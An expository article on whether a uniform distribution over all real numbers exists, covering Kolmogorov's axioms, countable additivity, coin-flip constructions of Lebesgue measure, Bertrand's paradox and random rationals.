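# Picking a real number at random, and whether a uniform distribution over all the reals exists

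## What a probability distribution is, and three meanings of "uniform"

A probability distribution is a rule that spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible results of a random process. A uniform distribution spreads it evenly, as with a fair die, where each of the six faces has probability 1/6. People often speak of "a random real number" as if every real number could be equally likely. The real numbers are all the points on the number line, which include the integers, the fractions, and numbers such as √2 and π that no fraction equals. Whether an even spread over all of them exists depends on what "even" means and on which rules a probability has to obey.

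For about two hundred years, the rules of probability were based on counting. Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and Abraham De Moivre in 1718 defined the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases that favour it, divided by the number of possible cases. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, describe how nineteenth-century writers extended this to continuous quantities by measuring length or area instead of counting cases. Both methods need a finite total to divide by. There are infinitely many integers and the real line has infinite length, so the definition doesn't apply to either.

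### Outcomes, events and the axioms

The modern rules date from 1933, when the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published a short German monograph that bases probability on six axioms. Its English translation, *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950), starts from a set of possible outcomes. An event is a set of outcomes, and it happens when the actual outcome belongs to it. Two coin tosses have four possible outcomes: HH, HT, TH and TT. The event "both tosses come out the same" is the set containing HH and TT.

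In plain words, the first five axioms are these:

1. If A and B are events, then so are "A or B", "A and B" and "A but not B".
2. The set of all outcomes is an event.
3. Every event A has a probability P(A), a real number that is never negative.
4. The set of all outcomes has probability 1.
5. If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The axioms do not require every set of outcomes to be an event, so some sets may have no probability. We will need this for Vitali's construction.

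Axiom 5 covers two events, but applying it repeatedly extends it to any finite number. The probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is therefore the sum of their probabilities, a property called finite additivity. For a fair die, the probability of an even number is the sum of the probabilities of a 2, a 4 and a 6, or 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2.

Countable additivity is the same rule for an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events. To see it at work, toss a fair coin until heads first appears and write down the number of the toss. Heads comes first on toss 1 with probability 1/2, on toss 2 with probability 1/4, on toss 3 with probability 1/8, and on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ. These events exclude one another, and

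1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.

An endless run of tails is conceivable, but its probability is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so that probability must be zero. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the lecturer asks for the chance that the first head comes on an even-numbered toss. Adding the probabilities for tosses 2, 4, 6 and so on gives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. He then points out that finite additivity alone does not allow adding infinitely many probabilities, so he introduces countable additivity as a further axiom.

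This example doesn't need the extra axiom. By finite additivity, the chance of an even number is at least the sum of the first n terms of 1/4 + 1/16 + ..., for every n, so it is at least 1/3. By the same reasoning, the chance of an odd number is at least 2/3. The two chances cannot add up to more than 1, so they must be exactly 1/3 and 2/3. The argument works because the probabilities of the separate outcomes add up to 1. Finite additivity allows the probabilities of such a list of outcomes to add up to less than 1, but countable additivity does not. A probability that satisfies the finite rule but not the countable one is called merely finitely additive. "Probability measure" on its own means one that is countably additive.

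Kolmogorov did not write countable additivity into his list directly. His Axiom VI concerns a shrinking sequence of events, each contained in the one before, with no outcome that belongs to all of them. The probabilities of such events must tend to zero. Given the other five axioms this comes to the same thing, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the event A splits into mutually exclusive events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Let Rₙ be what remains of A after the first n pieces. By finite additivity,

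P(A) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + ... + P(Aₙ) + P(Rₙ).

Every outcome in A belongs to some piece and drops out of the remainder once n reaches that piece. No outcome is therefore in every remainder, so by Axiom VI, P(Rₙ) tends to zero, and P(A) equals the infinite sum of the pieces' probabilities. If there are only finitely many events to begin with, the remainders must eventually be empty, and Axiom VI adds no further requirement.

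The first five axioms can be justified by frequencies. If two events exclude each other, the number of trials in which either happens is the sum of their separate counts. Kolmogorov had no such argument for the sixth. He wrote that any process people can observe involves only finitely many events, and that he limited himself "arbitrarily" to models that satisfy Axiom VI because researchers had found this useful. Some probabilists, most notably Bruno de Finetti, have rejected this restriction, and their main example is the fair lottery over the integers.

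### Countable, uncountable and dense sets

Countable additivity has to be limited to sequences of disjoint events. In the same MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the lecturer takes a square of side 1 and lets the probability of a region be its area. Each point then has probability zero. If probabilities added up over any collection of disjoint events, the square, which consists of its points, would also have probability zero, but by Axiom 4 it has probability 1. Countable additivity avoids this contradiction because the points of the square cannot be listed in a sequence.

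A set is countable if its members can stand in such a list. The integers are countable because the list 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, and so on eventually includes every integer. The rational numbers, which are fractions of whole numbers, are also countable, though this is less obvious. MIT OpenCourseWare lists those strictly between 0 and 1 by denominator: 1/2, then 1/3 and 2/3, then 1/4 and 3/4 (2/4 is already there as 1/2), then the fifths, and so on. Each fraction has a denominator, so it eventually appears in the list.

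The real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows this, and MIT OpenCourseWare presents a version using only numbers whose decimals consist entirely of 3s and 4s. Given any list of these numbers, we can build a new one by taking the first digit of the first number, the second digit of the second number, and so on, changing each 3 to a 4 and each 4 to a 3. The new number also consists of 3s and 4s, but it differs from every number on the list in at least one place, so the list is incomplete. Since no list can contain all of these numbers, no list can contain all the reals.

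The rationals are countable, meaning they can be put in a single list, but unlike the integers, they appear in every interval, however short. Any two distinct reals are more than 1/n apart for some whole number n, so a multiple of 1/n, which is rational, lies between them. A set of reals that has a member between any two distinct reals is called dense.

### Probabilities as areas

To define a probability measure on a countable set, it is enough to give each outcome a nonnegative probability so that the probabilities add up to 1. By countable additivity, the probability of any event is then the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes.

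This method fails on an uncountable set. TsviBT (2016) points out in *Uncountable sample spaces are way too large*, a short explainer on the forum LessWrong, that if the probabilities of single points sum to 1, at most countably many points can have a probability above zero. For a draw from an interval, that leaves nearly every point with probability zero, so probability has to be assigned to stretches of the line instead.

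A probability distribution over the real numbers is usually described by a density, a curve that never goes below the axis and has a total area of 1 beneath it. The probability that the draw falls between c and d is the area under the curve from c to d. *Continuous Random Variables* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) gives the example of a curve with height 3 between 0 and 1/3 and height 0 elsewhere. The total area is 3 × 1/3 = 1, and the probability of a draw between 0.1 and 0.2 is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The height can be greater than 1 because it is a probability per unit of length, not a probability.

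The area above a single point is zero because the strip has no width. So under any density, every individual number has probability zero, even though the draw always produces some number. In Orloff and Bloom's example, the probability that someone is exactly 5 feet 9 inches tall, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero, but a person can be that tall. Kolmogorov had already pointed out that although impossible events have probability zero, an event with probability zero need not be impossible. Much of what sounds strange about random reals comes from treating zero probability as impossibility.

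### Three meanings of "uniform"

For a die, "uniform" can reasonably mean only that every face has the same probability. On infinite sets, it can have several different meanings, three of which matter here.

Equal points means that every outcome has the same probability. Wenmackers (2023), in *Uniform probability in cosmology*, calls this singleton uniformity. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) notes that on an infinite set, the shared probability must be zero. If it were one in a million, for example, any two million outcomes would have a combined probability of 2.

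A distribution is uniform in the equal-lengths sense if any two intervals of the same length have the same probability. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal pieces, each must have probability 1/10, and if we divide it into a thousand, each must have probability 1/1000. The probability of any interval between 0 and 1 is therefore its length, and the density is a flat line at height 1. Programmers use this meaning when they ask a computer for a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

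Shift invariance means that sliding a set along the line leaves its probability unchanged. On a bounded interval, part of the set may slide off the end, so mathematicians bend the interval into a circle, and whatever passes 1 comes back in at 0. Shift invariance applies to every set that has a probability, including scattered ones, such as all the numbers with a 7 in their fifth decimal place. It also applies to intervals, so on the real line it implies that intervals of equal length have equal probability. Between 0 and 1 the flat density satisfies both requirements, but Klappenecker (2019) lists them separately, since no probability measure defined on every subset of that interval can satisfy both.

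Giving every point the same probability is much the weakest of the three meanings of "uniform" on the real line. The normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, meets this condition because it has a density over all the reals and so gives each of them probability zero, yet nobody would call it uniform. In its standard form, centred on 0, a draw lands between 0 and 1 about 34 percent of the time and between 3 and 4 about 0.13 percent of the time, a difference of a factor of roughly 260. Those intervals have the same length, and one is the other shifted by three units, so the normal distribution is not uniform in the sense of equal lengths or of shifts.

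The same is true on a bounded interval. Under Orloff and Bloom's density 3x² between 0 and 1, every point has probability zero, but the lower half of the interval has probability 1/8 and the upper half has probability 7/8.

So the bell curve already satisfies a request for a random real "with every real equally likely", but the person asking almost certainly means something more. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reaches this diagnosis in his blog post *Infinite linear probability distributions*. He observes that the bell curve gives every interval of the line a definite probability, so the infinity of the line doesn't cause the trouble. An arbitrary real number would need a density that stays level forever in both directions, and he asks how the area under it could add up to 1.

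Equal lengths is of little use for the integers, since each integer is an isolated point, but shift invariance still makes sense and is still a stronger requirement than equal points. Moving every even integer up by one gives the odd integers, so shift invariance gives the two sets the same probability, which must be 1/2 because every integer is in exactly one of them. *Uniform Probability on Infinite Spaces Considered Harmful* (2009) explains that equal points doesn't determine the probability of an even number if every integer has probability zero and only finite additivity is required. *On the probability that two random integers are coprime* (2018) also considers two other meanings of "uniform", one based on a set's share of the first n whole numbers as n grows, and one requiring each possible remainder on division by k to have probability 1/k.

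Which meanings of "uniform" are impossible therefore depends on the set. On the real line, every point can have the same probability, zero, because a probability measure doesn't have to add up the probabilities of uncountably many points. The impossible requirements there are equal probabilities for intervals of equal length and probabilities that stay the same under shifts. On a countably infinite set, such as the integers or the rationals, the probabilities of the points must sum to 1, so even giving every point the same probability is impossible.

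The next nine cases show which of these meanings a probability measure can satisfy, on which sets, and which requirement fails when it cannot. They also show which requirements one can drop to keep the rest, and what problems that causes when drawing inferences or making decisions.

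## A number between 0 and 1 drawn by coin flips

A uniform distribution does exist on a bounded interval, and a fair coin is enough to produce one. If we toss the coin over and over, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the results form the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. A 1 in the first place adds 1/2, in the second 1/4, in the third 1/8, and so on. If the first four flips are heads, tails, heads, heads, the number begins 0.1011, which equals 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 11/16. The later digits add at most 1/32 + 1/64 + ... = 1/16, so the number lies between 11/16 and 12/16.

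The first n flips narrow the number down to one of 2ⁿ intervals of length 1/2ⁿ. The 2ⁿ possible results are equally likely, so each interval has probability 1/2ⁿ, which is also its length. Neighbouring intervals share an endpoint, because dyadic fractions (those whose denominator is a power of 2) have two binary forms. For example, 1/2 is both 0.1000... and 0.0111.... The shared endpoints don't affect the probabilities, because the number is a dyadic fraction only if the flips are all heads or all tails from some point on, which has probability zero.

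### From binary intervals to Lebesgue measure

Because the interval from 1/5 to 1/√2 is not a union of finitely many of these binary intervals, we find its probability using lower and upper bounds. For a given n, the probabilities of the binary intervals of length 1/2ⁿ that lie wholly inside it add up to a lower bound. Including the two that contain its endpoints gives an upper bound, which is larger by 2/2ⁿ. As n grows, both bounds approach the interval's length, 1/√2 − 1/5, or about 0.507.

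We need countable additivity to handle scattered sets, so we have to check that it is consistent with the probabilities we already have. It is easiest to check Kolmogorov's Axiom VI, which requires that the probabilities of a shrinking sequence of events tend to zero if no outcome belongs to all of them. If each event in a shrinking sequence depends on finitely many flips and none is empty, we can build an outcome that belongs to all of them. For the first flip, we choose heads if every event contains an outcome that starts with heads, and otherwise tails. One of the two must work, because if one event had no outcome starting with heads and another had none starting with tails, the later event would be empty. We keep that flip fixed and choose the second in the same way, and so on. Each event depends on finitely many flips and contains an outcome that agrees with ours on those flips, so it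 contains ours too. A shrinking sequence of such events with no common outcome must therefore reach the empty set after finitely many steps, and its probabilities are zero from then on.

In *Uncountable Problems* (2019), the philosopher of science John Norton explains that the next step is to start with the intervals, whose probabilities nobody would want to give up, and add all the sets that countable unions and intersections produce from them. A theorem of Kolmogorov's guarantees that the probabilities extend to these sets in exactly one way. Assigning probability zero to every subset of a set that already has probability zero then gives Lebesgue measure, the standard extension of length to a very wide class of sets. A null set is a set of Lebesgue measure zero, which means it can be covered by intervals whose total length is as small as one likes. Some sets, such as the one Vitali constructed,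 still have no probability.

Lebesgue measure between 0 and 1 is uniform in all three senses: equal points, equal lengths and shift invariance.

### Probability zero and impossibility

In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101..., so to draw exactly 1/3, the flips have to match these digits at every place. They match the first n digits with probability 1/2ⁿ, so they match all of them with probability zero. Every other number between 0 and 1 also has probability zero, yet the probability of drawing some number in that range is 1.

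As with the points of a square, countable additivity doesn't require these zero probabilities to add up to 1, because no list contains all the points. Standard probability theory, as Norton notes, doesn't define a sum of uncountably many zeros. It does define the sum for a countable set, and that sum is zero, so the rationals have probability zero.

An outcome can have probability zero and still be possible. The numbers 2 and 1/3 both have probability zero, but no sequence of flips produces 2, while tails, heads, tails, heads and so on forever produces 1/3. Some philosophers object to this and demand regularity, which means that every possible outcome has a probability above zero.

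In everyday reasoning, people treat a tiny probability as an impossibility. Bru discusses this habit in *Les leçons de calcul des probabilités de Joseph Bertrand*. Some writers in the 1920s called it Cournot's principle, after the French philosopher Antoine Augustin Cournot. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand illustrated it with the Pont-Neuf in Paris, where one can safely predict that most people crossing on a given day will be under two metres tall. Bru similarly says that one can count on fewer than 900 heads in a thousand coin tosses.

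But the principle can't apply to every improbable event at once. Twenty flips have 1,048,576 possible results, each with a probability of about one in a million, and one of them has to occur. It's reasonable to rule out twenty heads in advance, but not to rule out every result. The same limit applies to events with probability zero. If someone names 1/3 before the flips begin, we can be confident that the draw will be a different number, but if they name the number after it is drawn, its zero probability is no reason for surprise.

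### What a finite number of flips can settle

Nobody can finish an infinite sequence of flips. Thienard (2007), in *Introduction aux lois de probabilites continues*, an article for mathematics teachers, points out that no experiment anyone could carry out corresponds to drawing a real number at random. A machine can generate as many decimals as we ask for in advance, but never a complete real number. Many questions about the number, however, don't require all of its digits.

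Suppose we want to know whether the number x is below some threshold c that isn't a dyadic fraction. Compare the flips with the binary digits of c, one at a time. While they agree, x could still turn out to be on either side. At the first disagreement we have the answer: x is below c if its digit is 0 and c's digit is 1, and above c if it's the other way round. (If c were dyadic, the later digits could still make the two numbers equal.)

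Each flip has probability 1/2 of disagreeing with the corresponding digit of c. We need more than n flips only if the first n all agree, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The average number of flips is the sum of these probabilities for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2.

So answering the question takes two flips on average, whatever c is, and the chance of needing more than twenty is less than one in a million.

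The same comparison gives the probability that x is below c. The first disagreement comes at place n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and x is then below c exactly when c has a 1 at that place. The probability is therefore the sum of 1/2ⁿ over the places where c has a 1, which is c itself written in binary. For c = 1/3 the 1s are at the even places, and the sum is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3, the same as the probability that the first head comes on an even-numbered toss.

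Testing whether x lies in an interval isn't much harder. For the interval between 1/5 and 1/√2, the first flip settles how x compares with one endpoint, because the first binary digit of 1/5 is 0 and that of 1/√2 is 1. Comparing x with the other endpoint takes two more flips on average, so the average total is three.

No finite number of flips can determine whether x is rational, even though x is irrational with probability 1. After a million flips, x still lies in an interval of length 1/2 to the power of a million, which contains both rationals and irrationals, as every interval does. A number is a borderline case for a yes-or-no question if there are both "yes" numbers and "no" numbers as close to it as one likes. The only borderline case for a threshold is c itself, while every number is a borderline case for rationality. Finitely many flips answer a yes-or-no question with probability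 1 if and only if its borderline cases form a null set.

In practice, a uniform draw between 0 and 1 is a procedure that produces as many digits as are needed to answer a given question. Thienard's objection matters for questions such as whether the number is rational, which no finite number of digits can settle.

### When an individual number counts as random

Twenty heads are as likely as any other particular result of twenty flips, but most people would say that a mixed sequence looks more random. In the 1960s the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf defined randomness for a single infinite sequence, and so for a single number rather than the process of drawing it.

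Every number x has a property that a draw has with probability zero, namely being equal to x, so we can't define a random number as one with no such properties. Sebastiaan Terwijn, a mathematical logician, concludes that there is no absolute notion of randomness. According to Terwijn, we have to choose a class of sets, and a number is random only relative to that class. Martin-Löf chose, roughly, the sets that a computer program can cover with intervals of arbitrarily small total length.

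A Martin-Löf test is a program that lists binary intervals in stages. The intervals at stage k have a total length of at most 1/2ᵏ. A number fails the test if it lies in at least one interval at every stage, and a number is Martin-Löf random if it doesn't fail any test.

No computable number is random in this sense. If a program can print the digits of x, another program can use the first k digits to produce an interval of length 1/2ᵏ that contains x, for every k. These intervals form a test that x fails. So every rational number fails, and so do √2 − 1 and π − 3, even though their digits look irregular. An uncomputable number can also fail. For example, x is uncomputable if every second digit is 0 and the others follow no computable rule. But the numbers whose first 2k digits fit this pattern fill intervals with a total length of 1/2ᵏ, so x fails the test built from those intervals.

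Yet almost every draw is Martin-Löf random. Because a program can list all the tests, we can combine them into one. Stage k of the combined test consists of stage k + 1 of the first test, stage k + 2 of the second, stage k + 3 of the third, and so on. Its total length is at most

1/2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1/2ᵏ⁺² + 1/2ᵏ⁺³ + ... = 1/2ᵏ.

A number that fails any test also fails this one, so the non-random numbers form a null set and the coin produces a random number with probability 1. But no finite run of flips can confirm that the number is random, because every later flip could give a zero, which would make the number computable and therefore not random.

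### Bertrand's change of scale

The coin produces a uniform x because we read the flips as the digits of x. We could just as well read them as the digits of x² and take the square root, but x would then have a different distribution. The probability that x is at most 1/2 would be 1/4 instead of 1/2, because x is at most 1/2 exactly when x² is at most 1/4.

Bertrand raised this problem in his *Calcul des probabilités* of 1889, using a number chosen at random between 0 and 100. The probability that it exceeds 50 seems to be 1/2. But the number exceeds 50 exactly when its square, which lies between 0 and 10,000, exceeds 2,500, and the probability of that seems to be 3/4. "The two problems are identical. Why are the two answers different?" he asks, in Sorin Bangu's translation, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017). His answer was that "at random" is not a sufficient instruction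 when there are infinitely many possible cases. Bru writes that Bertrand officially trusted equal chances only for an urn with finitely many balls.

Thienard traces the mistake to that urn. Bertrand gets two answers because he treats the numbers as equally likely balls in one urn and their squares as equally likely balls in another, but the square of a uniform number isn't uniform. The numbers from 0 to 0.1 have squares between 0 and 0.01, while those from 0.1 to 0.2 have squares between 0.01 and 0.04, an interval three times as long. Once we fix the distribution of the number, the distribution of its square follows, and both calculations give 1/2.

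That removes the contradiction for anyone who knows how the draw works, but not for someone who knows only that a quantity lies between 0 and 100. They might turn to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour one over another. Shackel argues in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that we can apply the principle to a continuous range only once we have a measure of the sets involved. The answer then depends on whether we measure x or x².

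### Jaynes's reply from symmetry

Bertrand's best-known example is the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. A chord is longer exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. If the midpoint's distance from the centre is uniform, the probability is 1/2. If the midpoint is uniform over the disc, it is 1/4, and if we fix one end of the chord and choose its angle uniformly, it is 1/3.

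The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought this problem had a unique solution. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he pictures someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so he argues that if there is a definite answer, it can't depend on either.

The condition on size excludes 1/3. Let F(a) be the probability that the midpoint lies within a times the radius from the centre. This happens exactly when the straw hits a smaller circle with the same centre and a times the radius. If the smaller circle must give the same distribution as the larger one, then F(ab) = F(a) × F(b), so F(a) must be a power of a. A uniform distance gives F(a) = a and a uniform midpoint gives F(a) = a², but a uniform angle doesn't give a power of a. The condition on position then excludes 1/4. For straws lying in a given direction, sliding the circle sideways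 shifts all their distances from its centre by the same amount, so those distances must be uniform, which leaves 1/2.

Jaynes also tried it with a colleague, Charles Tyler. They tossed broom straws from a standing position at a circle five inches across, and the chord lengths from the 128 straws that hit it closely matched his predicted distribution. He attributes this to lack of skill. Any other distribution would have to change when the circle moved slightly, and a person who can't reliably hit a given circle can't aim precisely enough to produce that change.

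The experiment confirms the answer for straws, but throwing straws is only one way to choose a chord. Thienard mentions another, which is to throw a marble blindly and take the spot where it stops as the chord's midpoint. If the marbles land evenly over the floor, moving, turning or resizing the circle again makes no difference, but the answer is 1/4. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that Jaynes's symmetries can produce all three of Bertrand's answers, depending on how one selects the chord, so they constrain the answer only after someone has specified the procedure.

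Shackel also rejects Jaynes's solution. Shackel rules out the answer 1/4 because choosing a chord's midpoint uniformly gives the set of all diameters probability zero. This objection seems too strong, since choosing the chord's distance from the center or its angle uniformly also gives the diameters probability zero.

Jaynes himself had no solution for the change of scale. He asks how probable it is that a mixture of water and wine is at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. If the proportion of wine is uniform, the answer is 1/2. If the ratio of water to wine is uniform, it is 1/3. Jaynes suggests that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the resulting symmetries. Bertrand's number and its square raise the same difficulty. For a number x between 0 and 1, it may seem natural to require that replacing x with 1 − x leave the distribution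 unchanged, which puts half the probability below 1/2. It would be just as natural to require this of replacing x² with 1 − x², which puts half the probability below 1/√2, or about 0.707.

### Norton's relabelling argument

Norton uses this second replacement to argue that even on an interval, the uniform distribution doesn't treat all outcomes alike. His standard is label independence, which requires every true statement about the chances to stay true however we rearrange the labels on the outcomes. A fair die meets this standard because a 6 is still as likely as a 1 after we rearrange the numbers on its faces.

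Relabelling the outcomes of a uniform draw between 0 and 1 can make the draw non-uniform. Suppose the outcome whose old label was √(1 − x²) gets the new label x. The new labels from 0 to 0.5 then belong to outcomes whose old labels ran from about 0.866 to 1, so their total probability is about 0.134 instead of 0.5. The new labels from 0.5 to 1 have the remaining probability of about 0.866.

Norton chose a relabelling rule that is its own inverse, so applying it twice restores the old labels. Each set of labels is therefore related to the other in the same way, and that relation gives no reason to regard either set as the right one. The only smooth relabellings of the interval that preserve the uniform distribution are x itself and 1 − x.

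To find what would satisfy the stricter standard, Norton assumes that intervals of equal length have equal support on at least one scale, and he allows every relabelling that is continuous and its own inverse. Every interval short of the whole then has the same support. For example, the interval from 0 to 0.1 has as much support as the interval from 0 to 0.9, which contains nine intervals of that size. Additive probabilities can't behave like this, so Norton gives up probability for such cases and uses a different logic of support.

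That is a lot to give up for a standard that few people have in mind when they ask for a uniform random number. If we allow only relabellings that preserve length, such as cutting the interval into pieces and rearranging them, the uniform distribution is unchanged. Swapping the interval's two halves, for example, is the same as exchanging heads and tails on the first flip. For Norton, physical facts have to justify choosing length as the measure. If defects are scattered randomly along a steel beam under uniform stress, the beam is equally likely to break in any two stretches of equal length. For the coin, the justification is that the flips are fair and that we read them as digits of x rather than x². Even then, the total length has to be finite, because we divide by it to turn lengths into probabilities.

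## A rational number drawn at random

No probability measure gives every rational number between 0 and 1 the same probability, even though they all lie in an interval of finite length. Although the rationals are dense in that interval, a number drawn uniformly from it is rational with probability zero.

### Covering the rationals with short intervals

The list 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on contains every rational strictly between 0 and 1. Choose a small length e, and centre an interval of length e/2 on the first rational, one of length e/4 on the second, and one of length e/2ⁿ on the nth. Every rational then lies in its own interval, and the lengths add up to

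e/2 + e/4 + e/8 + ... = e.

Some of these intervals overlap, so countable additivity doesn't apply directly. But we can trim from each interval whatever the earlier ones cover. The trimmed pieces don't overlap and still cover all the rationals, and their probabilities add up to at most e. So a uniform draw lands on a rational with probability at most e. Since we can make e as small as we like, that probability is zero.

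The proof uses only the fact that we can list the fractions, so every countable set of reals is a null set. The computable numbers are one such set, because each is printed by some program and there are only countably many programs.

The intervals need not cover everything, even though there is a rational between any two reals and each rational has an interval around it. If e = 1/10, for example, they all miss 1/√2. The square of 1/√2 is 1/2, which differs from the square of any fraction p/q in the list by at least 1/(2q²), because q² − 2p² is a whole number and cannot be zero. The difference of the squares is the difference of the numbers times their sum, which is less than 2, so the numbers differ by more than 1/(4q²). A fraction with denominator q appears no earlier than place q − 1 in the list, so its interval extends at most 1/(10 × 2^q) to either side. This is less than 1/(4q²) for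 every q. For q = 10, the distance is more than 1/400 and the interval extends at most 1/10,240. There are fractions as close to 1/√2 as we like, but they have large denominators, so they come late in the list and their intervals are too short to reach it.

The proof needs infinitely many intervals. If finitely many intervals cover the rationals between 0 and 1, their total length is at least 1, because any gap between them would contain a rational. In *Measure Theory*, Bogachev (2006) describes an older method of measuring a set, which compares finite collections of intervals inside the set with finite collections that cover it. No interval of positive length fits inside the rationals, while every finite cover has length at least 1, so this method leaves their length undefined. Lebesgue allowed covers with countably many intervals, which gives the rationals length zero.

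Whether a set is dense doesn't determine its probability. The rationals and the irrationals are both dense, but a uniform draw gives the rationals probability 0 and the irrationals probability 1. A set can also have high probability without being dense. If we remove the covering intervals with e = 1/10, the numbers left between 0 and 1 have probability at least 9/10. Yet they aren't dense in any interval, however short, because every interval contains a rational and we have removed the numbers around it.

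### Equal chances on a countable set

Suppose a draw must produce a rational number between 0 and 1, with every such rational having the same probability p. Countable additivity requires these probabilities to add up to 1, but they add up to infinity if p is positive and to zero if p is zero, so no value of p works.

As Wenmackers points out, this proof applies to any countably infinite set, whether its members are spread out like the integers or packed into an interval. A positive p contradicts finite additivity, because some finite set of rationals would have a probability above 1. Only the case p = 0 needs countable additivity. Wenmackers also notes that the proof assumes probabilities are real numbers, which rules out an infinitesimal p, one above zero but smaller than every positive real.

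The other two meanings of "uniform" fail for the same reason. Equal lengths would force every single rational to have probability zero, because each one lies in intervals as short as we like. Shift invariance would force all the rationals to have equal probabilities, because a shift by a rational amount around the circle can take any rational to any other. (Vitali's construction of a set with no probability also relies on rational shifts.)

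Cufaro Petroni (2019), in *Taking rational numbers at random*, makes the more general point that any probability measure on the rationals must give some individual rationals a positive probability. This rules out a bell curve over the rationals as well as a flat one.

We cannot pick a random rational by drawing uniform reals until one is rational. Each draw has probability zero of being rational, and by countable additivity, so does the chance that an endless sequence of draws ever produces one. Nor can we calculate what the result would be if a draw did succeed, because the usual formula for the probability of A given B divides the probability of "A and B" by the probability of B, and here both are zero.

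### Uneven distributions on the rationals

If we accept unequal chances, drawing a rational is easy. We can toss a fair coin until it lands heads and, if that takes n tosses, take the nth rational in the list. The result is 1/2 with probability 1/2, 1/3 with probability 1/4, 2/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so they define a probability measure on all sets of rationals.

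This draw strongly favours the start of the list. One of the first ten fractions comes up with probability 1,023/1,024. We could rearrange the list to favour other fractions, but some fractions will always be more likely than others. For any probability measure on the rationals, the probabilities along the list add up to 1, so some finite collection of fractions has at least 99 percent of the probability.

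Cufaro Petroni gets much closer to an even spread by choosing a denominator m at random and then a numerator from 0 to m, each equally likely. As the distribution of denominators spreads out and each denominator becomes less likely, the probability of each fraction approaches zero and the probability of each interval approaches its length.

For example, suppose m is the number of tosses needed to get heads with a coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses on average. By Cufaro Petroni's bounds, the probability of every interval is then within 0.014 of its length. But simple fractions are still more likely than others, because the draw can produce 1/2 as 1/2, 2/4, 3/6 and so on. It produces 1/2 about 0.28 percent of the time, roughly 6,000 times as often as 1/997. As the chance of heads tends to zero, so does the probability of every fraction. These limits don't add up to 1, so they don't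 form a probability measure.

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2011), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, keep the chances equal by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. They start from finite grids of multiples of 1/n, where n runs through 1, 1 × 2, 1 × 2 × 3 and so on. Every rational eventually belongs to the grid. Once a and b both do, the grid has exactly n(b − a) points from a up to but not including b. In their theory, every rational has the same infinitesimal probability, and the probability of an interval is proportional to its length. But probabilities are no longer real numbers, and a different rule for infinite sums replaces countable additivity.

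### The length rule

We can also keep real-valued probabilities and give up countable additivity. An exercise in the University of Helsinki's *Probability Theory Fall 2015, Problems 1* (2015) sets the probability of the rationals between a and b at b − a, and adds the lengths for a finite union of separate intervals. For instance, cutting the interval from 0 to 1 at 1/3 gives two parts with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, which add up to 1. The rule is finitely additive and gives equal probabilities to intervals of equal length.

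The length rule is not countably additive on the rationals between 0 and 1. A single rational r is the interval from r to r, so its probability is r − r = 0. There are countably many of these rationals, so countable additivity would give the whole set probability 0, but the length rule gives it 1 − 0 = 1.

The covering intervals also show that countable additivity fails, without summing probabilities of zero. With e = 1/10, the rationals in the nth interval have probability at most 1/(10 × 2ⁿ). Together these intervals contain every rational between 0 and 1, so countable additivity would limit the total probability to 1/10 rather than 1.

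On the reals, however, the same rule is countably additive. The difference appears when we remove the covering intervals one at a time. After any finite number of removals, what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 has probability at least 9/10, whether we count all the reals in it or only the rationals. 1/√2 and many other irrationals survive every removal, but no rational does, because each one disappears when we remove its own interval. The remaining sets of rationals therefore shrink and have no outcome common to all of them, yet their probabilities never fall below 9/10, which Kolmogorov's Axiom VI rules out.

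The length rule also leaves many questions unanswered. For example, it gives no probability that the fraction, in lowest terms, has an odd denominator, because the fractions with odd denominators don't form a finite union of intervals. We might hope to find this probability by approximating the draw with finite ones, but the answer depends on the approximation:

- If we draw evenly from the multiples of 1/3ᵏ between 0 and 1, the denominator is always odd.
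- If we use the multiples of 1/2ᵏ, it is even for every fraction except 0 and 1, so the probability of an odd denominator tends to zero.
- With Cufaro Petroni's method, the probability tends to 2/3. Half the time m is odd. A quarter of the time it is twice an odd number, and half of the numerators then cancel the 2. Continuing in this way gives 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3.

In all three cases, the probabilities of intervals approach their lengths. Someone who requires only finite additivity can therefore have a uniform distribution on the rationals, but has to choose among many that disagree about such questions. The arguments for requiring only finite additivity despite this are easiest to see in the fair lottery over the integers.

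### Why the two draws look the same

Suppose someone draws a number between 0 and 1 and tells us only its first three decimals. If the number is a uniform real, each of the 1,000 possible readings has probability 1/1000. The probabilities are the same if it is a rational drawn by the length rule, and the two draws also agree for any other fixed number of decimals. Ordinary experience with random numbers involves only such finite readings, so it doesn't show that only the uniform real draw satisfies countable additivity.

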